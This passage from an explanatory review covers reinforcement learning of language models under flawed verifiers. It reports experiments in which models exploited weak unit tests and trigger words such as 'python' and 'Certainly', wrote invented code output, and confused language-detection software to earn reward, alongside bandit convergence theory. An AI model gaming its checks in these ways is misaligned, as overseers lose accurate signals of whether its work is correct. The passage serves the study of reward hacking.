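The main registered question was whether training on the weaker tests would reduce performance on 292 held-out tasks, measured with the extra tests. For Qwen, the arm trained on the extra tests finished 0.20 points ahead, and the upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set for a tolerable loss. But training improved the models by only about 2 points, so the loss could still be more than a third of that gain. The other two families also stayed below the limit overall, though Llama's margin of error on the MBPP tasks alone extended beyond it.

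Zhang also tracked suspected false positives, meaning programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend. In a second registered experiment, Zhang trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps and again found no growth, this time in the share of groups where every passing program was suspect. The evidence against growth is good for DeepSeek, but the experiment would probably have missed a rise of about four points for Llama.

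An audit that took little compute predicted where the suspected false positives would appear. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and calculated what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. For Qwen, this share had a correlation of 0.80 with the share found in training, or 0.79 after allowing for task difficulty. On the 77 training tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were suspect, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

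| Measurement | Status | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the audit and training | Registered | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra share of suspected false positives on flagged tasks, in points | Registered | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
| Share of suspected false positives confirmed as wrong code | Exploratory | 47.57% | 45.37% | 62.78% |
| Loss from weaker tests on held-out tasks that the audit flagged, in points | Exploratory | 1.6 | −1.4 | Positive but uncertain |

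### Where the wrong programs came from

The range for Qwen's confirmed share is 36% to 61%, allowing for the clustering of suspect programs in a few tasks. Zhang's first set of rules for judging the programs gave 68.84%, and the figure fell as closer inspection revealed more defects in the extra tests. The Llama figure was checked the least.

The results in the last row of the table are inconsistent. For Qwen, the weaker tests seemed to lower the score by 1.6 points on held-out tasks of the kind they grade badly, but five tasks accounted for 60% of this drop. For DeepSeek, the effect was in the opposite direction.

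In the most informative exploratory analysis, Zhang picked 11 tasks with persistent false positives, sampled new programs from all three untrained models, and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On 9 of the 11 tasks (7 or 10 under other ways of averaging), these programs gave the characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained models' suspect programs did. Training had therefore mostly not introduced new kinds of mistake.

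The models also did not settle on a single wrong program. On the task with the most persistent problem, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and a search found no signs of deliberate test-cheating. Zhang also checked whether training had made suspect programs more probable relative to genuine ones in the DeepSeek and Llama models, and detected no effect above 0.001 to 0.0024 natural-log units per token. With an effect of 0.0024, a 100-token program could still have become about 27% more likely without the test detecting it.

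### Why "selected, not learned" is only partly reassuring

Zhang sums up these findings as selection rather than learning. The test suite does most of the selecting, by passing certain mistakes that the model was already making. Training then barely changed how common these mistakes were among rewarded programs. This is milder than lock-in and is evidence against the view that rewarded errors reinforce themselves, at least in short runs on many tasks at once.

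But the errors persisted. If the pass rate rises while the share of rewarded programs that are suspect stays at 15%, the model produces more suspect programs overall. The reward can't correct this, because it is the same for every passing program. On tasks where every passing program in the audit was suspect, only 14.9% of groups with mixed rewards contained a rewarded program that also passed the extra tests. On tasks with no suspect programs in the audit, the figure was 98.8%.

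The weaker tests also made progress look better than it was. The average reward during training was 8.37 points higher than in the other arm, but there was no matching advantage on held-out tasks.

### Stronger models and longer tasks

Zhang limits the claims to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short Python tasks and runs of a few hundred steps. Models this small may be unable to find many exploits. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a policy too weak to produce the behaviour that triggers a verifier's error can't exploit that error, and that Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it to cheat, unlike Qwen models of similar size. If feedback selects among existing paths, it has more exploits to select from in a more capable model. The errors in MBPP's tests may also be unusually mild, since Egashira and colleagues (2026), whom Zhang cites, saw some runs collapse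 when they injected repeated errors.

Exploitation does grow in some other settings. Zhang cites Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), who found that models exploited rubrics, or lists of grading criteria, more as training went on, and Zhao and colleagues (2026), whose measure of reward hacking in coding agents, the verification gap, widened by 28 points for each tenfold increase in code size. Mahmoud's result involves a different kind of verifier, and Zhao's involves longer tasks rather than longer training. Neither study repeats Zhang's comparison with a larger model, but both give reason to doubt that the flat trend would hold everywhere.

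An exploratory follow-up by Zhang included two much larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro. Of their MBPP programs that passed the original tests, 15.0% and 13.6% failed the extra ones, close to the 15.3% that the audit found for the untrained small model. Some of these failures probably come from defects in the extra tests, which affect every model. Still, greater capability didn't make suspected false positives much rarer among passing programs.

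The larger models' false positives were also harder to recognise. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reading code without running it, rated a genuine program above a confirmed false positive from the small models about 89% of the time. It did so only 62% of the time for its own programs, compared with 50% for guessing. MiMo-v2.5-Pro managed 59% on DeepSeek's programs, so these programs seem to be harder to judge, rather than DeepSeek rating its own work too generously.

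## Whether the update rule can settle on a worse path when the feedback is truthful

A system can settle on a worse path even if the verifier never makes a mistake, because chance affects which paths it tries and how those trials turn out. If the paths differ only in how often they succeed, choosing among them is a bandit problem. Whether the system finds the best path then depends on its update rule, its learning rate and how often it keeps trying the alternatives.

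### A rule that learns only from success

Linear reward-inaction is one of the simplest rules. It comes from mathematical psychology and from engineering research on learning automata, which are simple devices that adjust their choices in response to rewards. The system keeps no scores, only a probability for each path. If it chooses a path with probability p and the path succeeds, then

new p = p + a(1 − p)

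where a is the learning rate. The other paths' probabilities shrink by the factor 1 − a. A failure changes nothing.

*When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?* (Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès, 2004) analyses this rule for two paths. The better path's probability rises on average and can't exceed 1, so it must converge. It can't settle strictly between 0 and 1, because at a constant rate every success still moves it by a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. The system therefore always ends up using a single path, which can be the worse one.

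Suppose the better path always succeeds, the worse one succeeds half the time, both start at 50%, and a = 0.5. If the better path's current probability is x, the next reward goes to the worse path with probability

0.5(1 − x) ÷ (x + 0.5(1 − x)) = (1 − x)/(1 + x)

Each such reward halves x, so as long as only the worse path earns rewards, x runs through 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The chance that this continues forever is

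1/3 × 3/5 × 7/9 × 15/17 × 31/33 × … ≈ 0.12

The factors approach 1 so quickly that the product stays well above zero. The better path succeeds whenever the system tries it, so it earns no reward only in the 12% of runs in which the system never tries it. The worse path also wins some runs in which the better path earns rewards, which brings its total to about 20% of runs.

With a = 0.1, each reward for the worse path lowers x by only 10%, so many more factors are well below 1:

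0.5/1.5 × 0.55/1.45 × 0.595/1.405 × … ≈ 0.00003

| Learning rate a | Worse path earns every reward | Worse path wins in the end | Rewards in a row to go from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | about 20% | 6 |
| 0.2 | 0.6% | about 3% | 18 |
| 0.1 | 0.003% | about 0.07% | 38 |

A smaller learning rate makes settling on the worse path rare, because the system tries the better path many times before that path's probability gets low, but it also slows learning. Lamberton and colleagues proved that the chance of settling on the worse path goes to zero as the rate does, but stays above zero at a constant rate if the worse path sometimes succeeds.

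An update rate that shrinks over time can remove the risk of settling on a worse path. *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning* (Hopkins and Posch, 2003) describes an urn rule that statisticians proposed for assigning patients to treatments. Each treatment has its own type of ball in the urn. A ball drawn at random determines the next patient's treatment, and a success adds another ball of that type. As the urn fills up, each new ball changes the odds of the next draw less. In the long run, the rule assigns almost all patients to the treatment with the highest success rate.

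Suppose the urn starts with one ball per path and the worse path earns the first ten rewards. The better path then has a 1 in 12 chance of being chosen next, compared with 1 in 2,048 under reward-inaction with a = 0.5. After n such rewards, its chance under the urn rule is 1/(n + 2). The sum of these chances over all n is infinite, which guarantees that the system will eventually try the better path again. Under reward-inaction with a constant rate, the sum is finite, so the system may never try it again.

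Reward-inaction never settles on the worse path if the learning rate on the n-th trial is 1/(n + 1), whatever the paths' success rates. It still can if the learning rate shrinks much more slowly, such as in proportion to 1/√n. But according to *How fast is the bandit?*, the 1/(n + 1) rate makes learning too slow to be useful when two paths have similar success rates. On average, the worse path's probability eventually shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n^d, where d is the difference in success rates. If the paths succeed 60% and 55% of the time, reducing that probability tenfold takes about 10²⁰ times as many trials.

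### Scores that stop changing

Systems that store a score for each path also learn from failures, but only about the path they used. If they always choose the highest-scoring path, one unlucky trial can make them stop testing a good path.

In the earlier example, a sound method works nine times in ten and a poor one works six times in ten. Here, each method's score is the average of its rewards so far, and the system tries the sound method first. The sound method has a 10% chance of failing, which would make its score 0. If the poor method then passes on its first trial, its average stays above 0, so the system never uses the sound method again. This sequence alone makes the system settle on the poor method in 6% of runs.

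A constant learning rate has the opposite effect here from its effect in reward-inaction. At a rate of 0.2, the sound method's score stays at 0.4 after its unlucky trial, but the poor method's score keeps fluctuating, and five failures in a row bring it below 0.4 from any starting point. Such a run occurs within about 160 uses on average, and the system then tries the sound method again. If the scores are averages instead, the fluctuations die out and the system can keep using the poor method permanently.

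For a path's score to converge to its true success rate, the usual conditions are:

- The system tries the path infinitely often.
- The learning rates add up to infinity, so that the score can move away from any starting value.
- The squares of the learning rates have a finite sum, so that the noise from individual rewards dies out.

A rate of 1/k on the k-th update meets both conditions. A rate of 1/k² shrinks too fast to meet the first, and a constant rate doesn't meet the second. But no rate can correct the score of a path that the system has stopped trying. To keep trying every path, the system can occasionally choose one at random. These random choices can become rarer over time, for instance with probability 1/t on trial t, because the probabilities still add up to infinity. The system can then use the highest-scoring path in nearly all trials and still end up with accurate scores.

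With a constant rate a, the score of a path with success rate p keeps fluctuating around p, with a long-run variance of

a/(2 − a) × p(1 − p)

With true success rates of 0.9 for the sound method and 0.6 for the poor one, an update rate of 0.2 gives their scores standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.16, so the scores will sometimes be in the wrong order even if the system tests both methods constantly. At an update rate of 0.02, the standard deviations are 0.03 and 0.05, and the order will almost never reverse.

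The need for continued sampling is easy to overlook, even in proofs. *A formal proof of the ε-optimality of absorbing continuous pursuit algorithms* (Zhang, Granmo and colleagues, 2014) discusses a family of learning automata that store a score for each action and, after every reward, raise the probability of the action with the highest score. For almost three decades, researchers accepted proofs that these automata find the best action with a probability as close to 1 as desired if the learning rate is small enough. The proofs showed that the scores would probably be in the right order at any given late time, but the researchers assumed from this that the scores would stay in that order forever, which doesn't follow unless the system keeps trying every action.

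Others repaired the proof for the original algorithm by letting the learning rate shrink. Zhang, Granmo and colleagues proved the result for a version that keeps the rate constant and stops learning once one action's probability passes a threshold. Their proof requires only that the best action's probability rise on average from some point on, not that the scores stay in order forever.

### How quickly a policy gradient commits

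A policy gradient needs no separate exploration step if it keeps enough probability on the alternatives. In the simplest version, each path has a number called its preference, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that preference. This formula is known as softmax. After each trial, the ordinary policy gradient makes two changes:

chosen path's preference rises by η × reward × (1 − its probability)

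every other path's preference falls by η × reward × its own probability

where η is the learning rate. As the chosen path's probability approaches 1, both changes approach zero, so the policy commits more and more slowly.

The natural policy gradient does not slow down in this way. When it estimates the gradient from a single trial, it raises the chosen path's preference by η × reward ÷ the path's probability, which is at least η × reward however dominant the path already is.

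Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, introduced the committal rate to measure this difference. If the system happens to choose the same path on every trial, that path's committal rate is the largest exponent κ (or the upper limit, if there is no largest) for which the total probability of all other paths shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^κ, where t is the number of trials. They proved that an algorithm is guaranteed to find the best path only if κ is at most 1 for every worse path.

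The limit is 1 because of how the chances of trying something else add up. If the other paths' probability on trial t is 1/(t + 1), the chance of not choosing any of them in T trials is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1)

which goes to zero. If the probability is 1/(t + 1)², the corresponding product never falls below 1/2, so the system has a 50% chance of never trying another path.

The ordinary softmax gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1, while the natural gradient's is infinite because the alternatives lose probability exponentially fast. Suppose the better of two paths always earns 1 and the worse 0.5, both start at 50%, and η = 1. If the system happens to choose the worse path ten times in a row, the better one still has a 9.4% probability under the ordinary gradient, but only 0.3% under the natural gradient. By the same calculation, the natural gradient has about a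 24% chance of choosing the worse path on every trial forever. These rewards have no noise, so the failure comes entirely from the choice of which path to try.

With exact gradients, which would require knowing every path's reward, the natural gradient is much faster than the ordinary one and always finds the best path. Mei and colleagues proved that when the system has to learn from its own trials, no algorithm in a broad class can both be certain to converge to the best path and have a chance of converging faster than 1/t. The class consists of algorithms that treat the best path and at least one worse path alike. They suggest that this trade-off explains why widely used algorithms related to the natural gradient, such as PPO, give such different results with different random seeds.

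Subtracting a suitable baseline from the reward can avoid this trade-off. In the example, a baseline of 0.75 changes the worse path's reward to −0.25 and the better path's to +0.25, so choosing the worse path lowers its probability. Mei and colleagues proved that the natural gradient always succeeds with a baseline between the best and second-best rewards. But knowing where to set this baseline requires already knowing a good deal about the answer.

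### Convergence at any constant rate

An algorithm is certain to succeed only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse path, but this condition isn't sufficient. An algorithm that never changes its probabilities meets it without learning anything. *Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2024) proves that the ordinary softmax gradient, with a separate preference for each path, is certain to bring the probability of the best path to 1 in the limit. This holds at any constant learning rate, even when rewards are noisy. The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that no two paths have the same average reward.

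The proof first shows that the system can't keep choosing a single path forever. If it tried all the others only finitely often, their preferences would stay within finite limits. The favourite's preference would too, because its increases are proportional to the others' total probability, which would have a finite sum over all trials. But then every path would keep at least a fixed positive probability, so the system would try all of them infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

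With two paths, the system therefore keeps trying both. On average, the preference for the better path rises and the preference for the worse one falls, and over many trials these trends become larger than the noise.

With more paths, the system still tries the best one infinitely often. Suppose instead that it tried the best path only finitely often. It would then try at least two inferior paths infinitely often, and the worst of these would eventually earn less than the policy's average reward. The updates would lower that path's preference on average, so its probability could not keep growing relative to that of the best path. But a path that the system tries infinitely often must at times become arbitrarily more probable than one it has stopped trying, which is again a contradiction. Given that the system keeps trying the best path, a similar argument eliminates the others one at a time,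 starting with the worst.

Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, obtained the same result for a continuous-time version. They also allow ties between inferior paths, as long as there is only one best path.

### How long "eventually" can take

These theorems don't limit how long learning can take. *Small steps no more* illustrates this with a simulation of four paths whose average rewards were 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. The simulation had ten runs of a million trials at each of four learning rates (1, 10, 100 and 1,000). All runs at rates of 1 and 10 found the best path quickly. At 100, one run was still far from the best reward at the end, and at 1,000, three were. These runs had put almost all their probability on an inferior path, so they rarely tried the others. Another run at 100 recovered after a long period of hardly any progress.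 The theorem implies that the stuck runs would eventually recover too, but stopping after a million trials would have left them on the wrong path.

Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, studied how much reward the system loses along the way. The usual measure is regret, the total expected reward lost compared with always using the best path. For two paths, they found a threshold for the learning rate close to the gap Δ between the paths' average rewards. Below it, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials T. Above it, in some problems, regret grows at least about as fast as

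T^(1 − Δ/η)

In the difficult example, one path always returns 0 and the other returns 1 slightly more often than −1. A few unlucky results at the start can make the better path so rare that the system takes a very long time to shift back to it. With a gap of Δ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, regret grows about as fast as the square root of T, so going from 10,000 to a million trials multiplies it by at least about ten. The factor is about 63 with η = 1, whereas it would be 1.5 under logarithmic growth. The system can still succeed eventually, since the average loss per trial goes to zero. Choosing a safe η requires knowing how small the gap might be, which is usually unknown when the paths are unfamiliar.

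More paths make the problem harder. In *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) considers two good paths with nearly equal rewards and a large number of very poor ones. As the system eliminates the poor paths, their probability moves unevenly to the two good ones. The system effectively picks one of the two at random unless the learning rate is about as small as the square of the gap in reward between them. By the time the poor paths are gone, the slightly better path may be so improbable that the system keeps losing reward at a nearly constant rate for a very long time.

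In a companion paper, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), Lattimore proves that regret stays low if the learning rate is at most

(smallest gap)² ÷ (120 × largest gap × log(number of trials × number of paths))

For ten paths, a million trials, a smallest gap of 0.1 and a largest gap of 0.5, the limit is about 0.00001. Such limits are very cautious. In the four-path simulation, an earlier theorem would have required a rate below 0.00007, yet rates of 1 and 10 worked in every run. But the rewards in that simulation had little noise, and ten runs can't rule out a rare failure.

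Jia and Ouyang allow larger rates, which have to shrink only in proportion to the number of paths. But their limit on regret includes a term that at least doubles with each additional path. For 30 paths, that term contains a factor of more than 500 million, so the limit gives little assurance about any training run of realistic length.

### Shared parameters and group averages

In a language model, paths share parameters instead of having separate preferences, so an update meant for one path also changes the preferences for others. Whether the update rule can settle on the best path therefore depends partly on how the parameters link the paths.

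Sharing a parameter between paths can prevent the update rule from learning to favor the best one. Suppose a single parameter w gives three paths preferences of 0, w and 2w, and the second path is the best. Its preference is always halfway between the other two, so no learning rate or amount of training can raise its probability above one third, which it reaches at w = 0.

*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation (2025)* extends the result for any constant learning rate to preferences that are weighted sums of shared features, but only under conditions on those features. A language model's preferences depend on its parameters in a much more complicated way. The model has far more parameters than the example, so it is more likely to be able to represent the best path, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

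GRPO's group normalisation also makes its update rule different from the one in the softmax proofs, which cover one trial at a time without a baseline. The closest negative result is Mei and colleagues' proof that another normalised gradient algorithm can get stuck on a worse path. That algorithm divides by the size of the gradient estimate, while GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in a group, so the result doesn't carry over directly.

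Subtracting the mean removes one cause of lock-in, at least when each path has its own preference. If every rollout in a group uses the same path, the advantages all multiply the same gradient and add up to zero, so the update is zero. A sequence of groups that contain only the worse path therefore leaves its probability unchanged, even if some rollouts pass. Under the natural gradient without a baseline, the same sequence would make the worse path dominant.

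When the better path appears, the update favours it on average. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight uses a path that passes 90% of the time, and the other seven use one that passes 60% of the time. The better path's average advantage is about +0.75 when it passes and −1.13 when it fails, which gives an overall average of about +0.56 at its 90% pass rate. This agrees with the drift equation for GRPO. However, a rare path may take a long time to appear, and it may fail the first time it does.

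### The path with the highest reward

These convergence proofs concern the path with the highest average *reward*, which is the best path only if the verifier is accurate. Suppose the incorrect list program from the beginning always passes its three tests, while the model's attempts at a correct method fail 5% of the time because of syntax errors. If these are the only two paths and each has its own preference, the theorem in *Small steps no more* guarantees that the probability of the incorrect program will converge to 1, and more exploration would only make this outcome more reliable.

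If both methods always pass, that theorem doesn't apply, because their average rewards are equal. For reward-inaction at a constant rate, Lamberton and colleagues proved that the system still settles on one of them, and that the chance of it settling on each method equals that method's initial probability. If the model starts by choosing the incorrect program 70% of the time, it has a 70% chance of settling on that program permanently.

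## Whether the verifier's errors are random or repeat themselves

The incorrect list program passes its three tests every time the model writes it. The experiments behind the "rate, not fate" view contain no errors of this kind, because Rad and colleagues flipped verdicts at random, separately for each rollout. A wrong program that passed once could easily fail the next time. This difference explains much of the disagreement between the first two views.

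Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) define random and systematic verifier errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. A random error depends only on chance and on whether the output is correct. A systematic error depends on the problem or on some property of the output, such as its format or a keyword.

Suppose half of a model's outputs are right, and the verifier accepts all of these and 10% of the wrong ones, a false-positive rate of 10%. If it accepts wrong outputs at random, every wrong path earns less on average than a right answer, and the false-positive rate stays at 10% however long training runs. If it instead accepts every wrong output that contains a certain word, training removes only the other wrong outputs. If the ratio of right answers to wrong outputs with the word stays at ten to one, the model ends up right 91% of the time. The false-positive rate rises to 100%, even though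 the verifier hasn't changed, because all the remaining wrong outputs contain the word.

An error can affect many rollouts at once and still average out. This happened with the whole-group flips by Plesner and colleagues, which changed each time a task came up. Errors do damage when the verifier gives the same wrong verdict whenever the same behaviour appears.

Real verifiers often seem to repeat their errors. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examined 24,998 groups of eight answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B gave to maths problems. Errors by rule-based verifiers had a correlation of 0.53 within groups, so a group of eight carried about as much information about the errors as 8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.53), or 1.7, independent answers. The correlation was high for answers with square roots (0.69) and close to zero for answers with units written as text, which suggests that some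 errors come with particular answer forms. But some problems are harder to grade than others, which alone would produce a correlation, and Xin didn't separate the two causes.

### Adding one error at a time

Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums of decimals such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these exactly, so the researchers always knew what reward an answer received and whether it was correct. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO for 500 steps, with four attempts at each of 64 new problems per step. They chose the difficulty so that both models solved about 20% of problems at the start and about 90% after training with an accurate verifier. They then built different errors into the verifier.

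They describe three outcomes. In a delay, true accuracy lags behind but eventually reaches a similar level. In a plateau, it improves but levels off well below that. In a collapse, it falls, sometimes almost to zero. The table shows how many of 500 new problems each trained model solved on the first attempt.

| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
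| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common equation format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

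Calling the effect of random errors a "delay" is partly a prediction that OLMo would catch up. The two runs with random errors don't confirm this, because OLMo was still 6 to 14 points behind after 500 steps. But random errors clearly did less damage than the systematic false positives, even though the verifier accepted half of all wrong answers.

Some of the improvement to the 64–69% plateaus may come from the model making less random choices. The untrained Qwen model solved 20.6% of the problems at the standard sampling temperature but 53.3% at a lower one, which makes its choices less random.

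The near-miss error shows how a plateau forms. With a 10% tolerance, the verifier accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6 for the sum above, whose answer is 79.637. The models learned to give answers in such ranges so quickly that the false-positive rate was close to 1 by about step 50. After that, nearly every rollout in a group passed and nearly all advantages were zero, so there was little training signal for getting the last digits right. The models didn't get worse, because getting close to the right answer takes most of the same skills as finding it.

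Egashira and colleagues then removed one side of the tolerance, so that the verifier accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. This verifier made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse, especially for OLMo, where accuracy collapsed. They suggest that the one-sided reward pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate. The right answer is at the edge of the accepted range, rather than in the middle, where aiming for it would be safest. A model that is often slightly off therefore earns more reward by shifting its answers toward the middle of the range.

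### Errors that the model learns to avoid

In the most extreme test of false negatives, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, but the share soon fell as Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo began inserting repetitive English words that confused the language-detection software. Both models then learned to do the sums, but later than with an accurate verifier.

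Systematic false negatives therefore become rarer during training, while systematic false positives become more common. The model can get around a false negative by writing the right answer differently, but it can exploit a false positive without finding the right answer at all. The exception is a false negative that the model can't get around. Egashira and colleagues note that if a verifier rejects every answer in some domain, the model has nothing to learn from there.

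Two errors can also interact. In one test, the verifier rejected answers in English and accepted wrong answers containing "Certainly", and the English rule took priority. Qwen again switched to Chinese, which kept it from using "Certainly", and its training was only delayed, while OLMo's collapsed completely.

### Which triggers do harm

"Certainly" and "python" both guaranteed a reward. Models trained with "certainly" mostly put it at the start of otherwise normal reasoning. Those trained with "python" began to write Python code, which they couldn't run, followed by an invented output, so rewarding the word also rewarded this behaviour. For the sum above, one model gave −33.054.

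Egashira and colleagues measure this with conditional advantage:

conditional advantage of a trigger = average true advantage of the outputs that contain it

The true advantage is what an accurate verifier would give. Suppose two of four rollouts are right, so the four true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the trigger appears in both right rollouts and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about +0.33. A positive value means rollouts with the trigger are better than average.

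To test whether this predicts the outcome, they used three-token phrases as triggers. They sampled 10,240 outputs from the untrained model and found 149 suitable phrases, each appearing in 5–15% of the outputs. They trained once with each of the 30 phrases that had a positive conditional advantage, and once with each of about a quarter of the 119 that had a negative one. Four cases illustrate the results.

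| Phrase that earns the reward | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to produce plateaus even when they were fairly rare, because they spread with the correct reasoning they accompanied. For phrases with a negative conditional advantage, whether a plateau occurred depended on their starting frequency. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the model ended up repeating them instead of answering. "Let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage but less than half the starting frequency, and it disappeared as the model learned to do the sums.

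Frequency probably matters because the phrase has to spread before the model gets good at arithmetic. With four rollouts per problem, a phrase with a frequency of 12.8% appears in about 42% of groups, and one with a frequency of 5.9% appears in about 22%, so the rarer phrase spreads more slowly. As the model's arithmetic improves, the phrase earns less extra reward, and right answers that don't contain it make it rarer.

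The evidence for this rule is limited to one training run per phrase, and a time limit stopped 18 of the runs before the planned 300 steps. "Rare" here means about one output in twenty. In the most extreme case, the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the verifier were accurate. This fits the view that feedback only selects among paths the model already has.

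Some triggers are hard to exploit even when they are common. When the verifier accepted any output within a certain range of lengths, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and training was only delayed. Training suffered more when the range was around 300 tokens, the length the models' correct answers tended towards anyway.

Otherwise, the same three outcomes appeared with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms (apart from a slight late decline in one plateau) and with the larger OLMo3-32B. The instruction-tuned model was less predictable. With near misses, it collapsed at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this model could already get close to the right answer, so the reward gave it no incentive to improve, but that would explain a plateau better than a collapse.

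### When the error occurs only some of the time

A systematic error can occur only some of the time. When "python" earned the false reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy first fell, began to recover after about step 100, and ended below the level it reached with an accurate verifier. At 50%, neither model exploited the word, and training was almost normal. The plateaus from "Certainly" and near misses also became milder as these errors became less frequent.

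*Checking the Checkers* attributes the harmless result when the error occurs 50% of the time to a low conditional advantage. But conditional advantage depends only on which outputs contain the trigger and whether they are right, so making the error less frequent doesn't directly change it. Average reward explains the result better. An output with fake Python code earns about 1.0, 0.8 or 0.5 on average when the error occurs 100%, 80% or 50% of the time. Qwen's ordinary arithmetic earns about 0.2 at first and can reach about 0.86, so it can never overtake fake code that always earns 1, but it can narrowly overtake fake code that earns 0.8 and easily overtake fake code that earns 0.5. Qwen's decline and recovery at 80% fit this pattern.

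### Using an accurate verifier now and then

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty verifier with the accurate one at regular intervals. Where the faulty verifier alone had caused a plateau, using the accurate one every tenth step turned the plateau into something more like a delay. With "python", the same interval only slightly slowed the collapse in accuracy, but using the accurate verifier every second step prevented it.

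In most cases the models kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning, and the false-positive rate still rose to 1. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so the models learned almost nothing from the steps that used it, and nearly all further learning came from the steps that used the accurate verifier. If the accurate verifier became unavailable, the models would still tend to produce the trigger, and the faulty verifier could not distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

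The difference between the two intervals probably depends on whether the model still produces any right answers. A model that is right 0.6% of the time, as Qwen was after its collapse, produces at least one right answer in only about 2% of groups of four. In the other 98%, an accurate verifier marks every rollout wrong, and the model learns nothing from them.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

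An error can also recur whenever a particular problem comes up, rather than whenever a particular wording does. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied answer keys that contain wrong answers, starting from the wrong answers that Shao and colleagues had rewarded. In a sample of 20 of these "wrong" answers, 8 were right, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checking software had failed to recognise an equivalent form. After a fuller check with GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems.

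They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong answers, going through the data three times with 16 rollouts per problem. The model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME problems and 8.5 lower on AMC problems than when trained on right answers. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in the required box. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

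Even when trained on only wrong answers, the model did better than the untrained one on a single attempt, so "destructive" is too strong a word for some of these results. It did fall up to 6.1 points behind when both had several attempts. The model likely improved because habits such as boxing the answer carry over to other problems and the wrong numbers don't. Random numbers in the answer key did more damage and left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started.

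The wrong answers came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself, not from another model, as Egashira and colleagues describe them. This matters because the model already tended to give these answers. Its average training reward was about 2.5 times as high with the wrong answers as with the right ones, and its outputs became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", which resembles the early lead Guu and colleagues described.

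None of five modified training algorithms consistently did better than ordinary GRPO when half the answers in the answer key were wrong. One of the five was the forward correction by Cai and colleagues. Zhu and Kang gave it the true share of wrong answers, but it assumes the same error rates for every problem, so it can't make up for a key that is always wrong on some problems and always right on others.

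Human mistakes had a similar effect in much larger models. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original examples and, separately, on the corrected ones. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower with the original examples than with the corrected ones.

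### Why a positive J can mislead

The rest of this argument is inferred from the update rule and has not been proved. According to *Checking the Checkers*, nobody has yet developed a theory of exploitable errors for group-based training comparable to Rad and colleagues' analysis of random errors.

If each wrong path w has its own acceptance rate b, and a is still the rate for right solutions, the advantage gap in Rad and colleagues' equation becomes

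advantage gap between right solutions and path w = (a − b)/σ

J is the average of a − b over all the wrong solutions the model currently produces, so a − b can be much smaller for a particular path, and the update then discourages that path much less. For the incorrect list program, b is 1, so a − b is zero if right solutions always pass and negative if they sometimes fail. The update therefore favors this program at least as much as a right solution, even when J is high.

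This explains why a wrong path can survive, but not why accuracy collapsed with "python". The verifier in that experiment accepted every right answer, so J couldn't fall below zero. In that case, the equation for right and wrong solutions predicts that accuracy will stagnate at worst.

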